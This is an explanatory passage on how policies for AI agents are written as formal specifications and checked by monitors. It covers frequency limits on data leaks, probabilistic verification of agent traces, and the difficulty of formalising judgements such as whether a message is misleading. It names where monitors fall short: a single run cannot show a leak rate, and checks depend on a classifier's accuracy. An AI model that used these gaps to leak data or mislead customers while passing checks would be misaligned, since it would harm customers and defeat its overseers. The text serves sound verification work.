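The policy "the agent leaks customer data in at most 1% of runs" limits a frequency. Two agents can have exactly the same possible runs even if one leaks data in 0.1% of its runs and the other in 50%. LTL, CTL and HyperLTL formulas depend only on which runs are possible, so they cannot distinguish the two agents. Probabilistic computation tree logic can express the limit as P≤0.01(F leak).

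A monitor that observes a single run can't check a policy that limits how often an agent leaks information. A company would have to observe 299 independent runs without a leak to be 95% confident that the leak rate is no higher than 1%.

Probability can also describe uncertainty about a single run. Suppose a classifier estimates that each of ten documents has a 10% chance of being confidential, and the agent uses all ten in an email. A program that counts a document as confidential only when its estimated chance is above 50% will count none of them as confidential. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one document is confidential is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

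*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that carries such estimates through the whole derivation. It translates the agent's trace into Datalog facts and rules, gives the initial facts probabilities, and builds a graph of the conclusions that follow from them. It then turns each logical step into a polynomial, such as x + y − xy for "x or y". If two independent facts have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the probability that at least one is true is 28%. If the facts may not be independent, that probability can be anywhere from 20% to 30%, so checking it against a limit of 25% would require more information.

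If another program does this calculation before each email, LTL can express the remaining rule as G(send → risk ≤ 0.01). The hard part is then evaluating the proposition risk ≤ 0.01, which is only as accurate as the classifier's estimates.

### Judgements about the meaning of text

The rule "never send a customer a misleading message" has a short formula, G ¬misleading. The difficulty is in deciding whether a message is misleading, and a more powerful logic wouldn't help with that.

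Fact-checking has the same problem. Suppose a news agent may not repeat any claim that its editors have already found to be false. To enforce this rule, a program has to decide whether a new sentence makes the same claim as an old one. *SoK* notes that automated systems do this routinely, although the field has no stated criterion for when two claims are the same. Without one, people who agree on the formula can still disagree about whether the agent has broken the rule.

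A drafter can at least test whether the classifier's judgements are consistent. If it counts "the bridge closed in May" as a repeated claim, it should also count "in May, the bridge shut". This test compares two inputs, so a single trace is not enough to run it. A classifier that passes may still be consistently wrong.

The alternative is to replace the judgement with a condition that a program can check exactly. For example, the shop could let its agent quote delivery dates only from the order database. The formula would then reliably reject an invented date, but it would accept a message that misleads the customer with correct dates.
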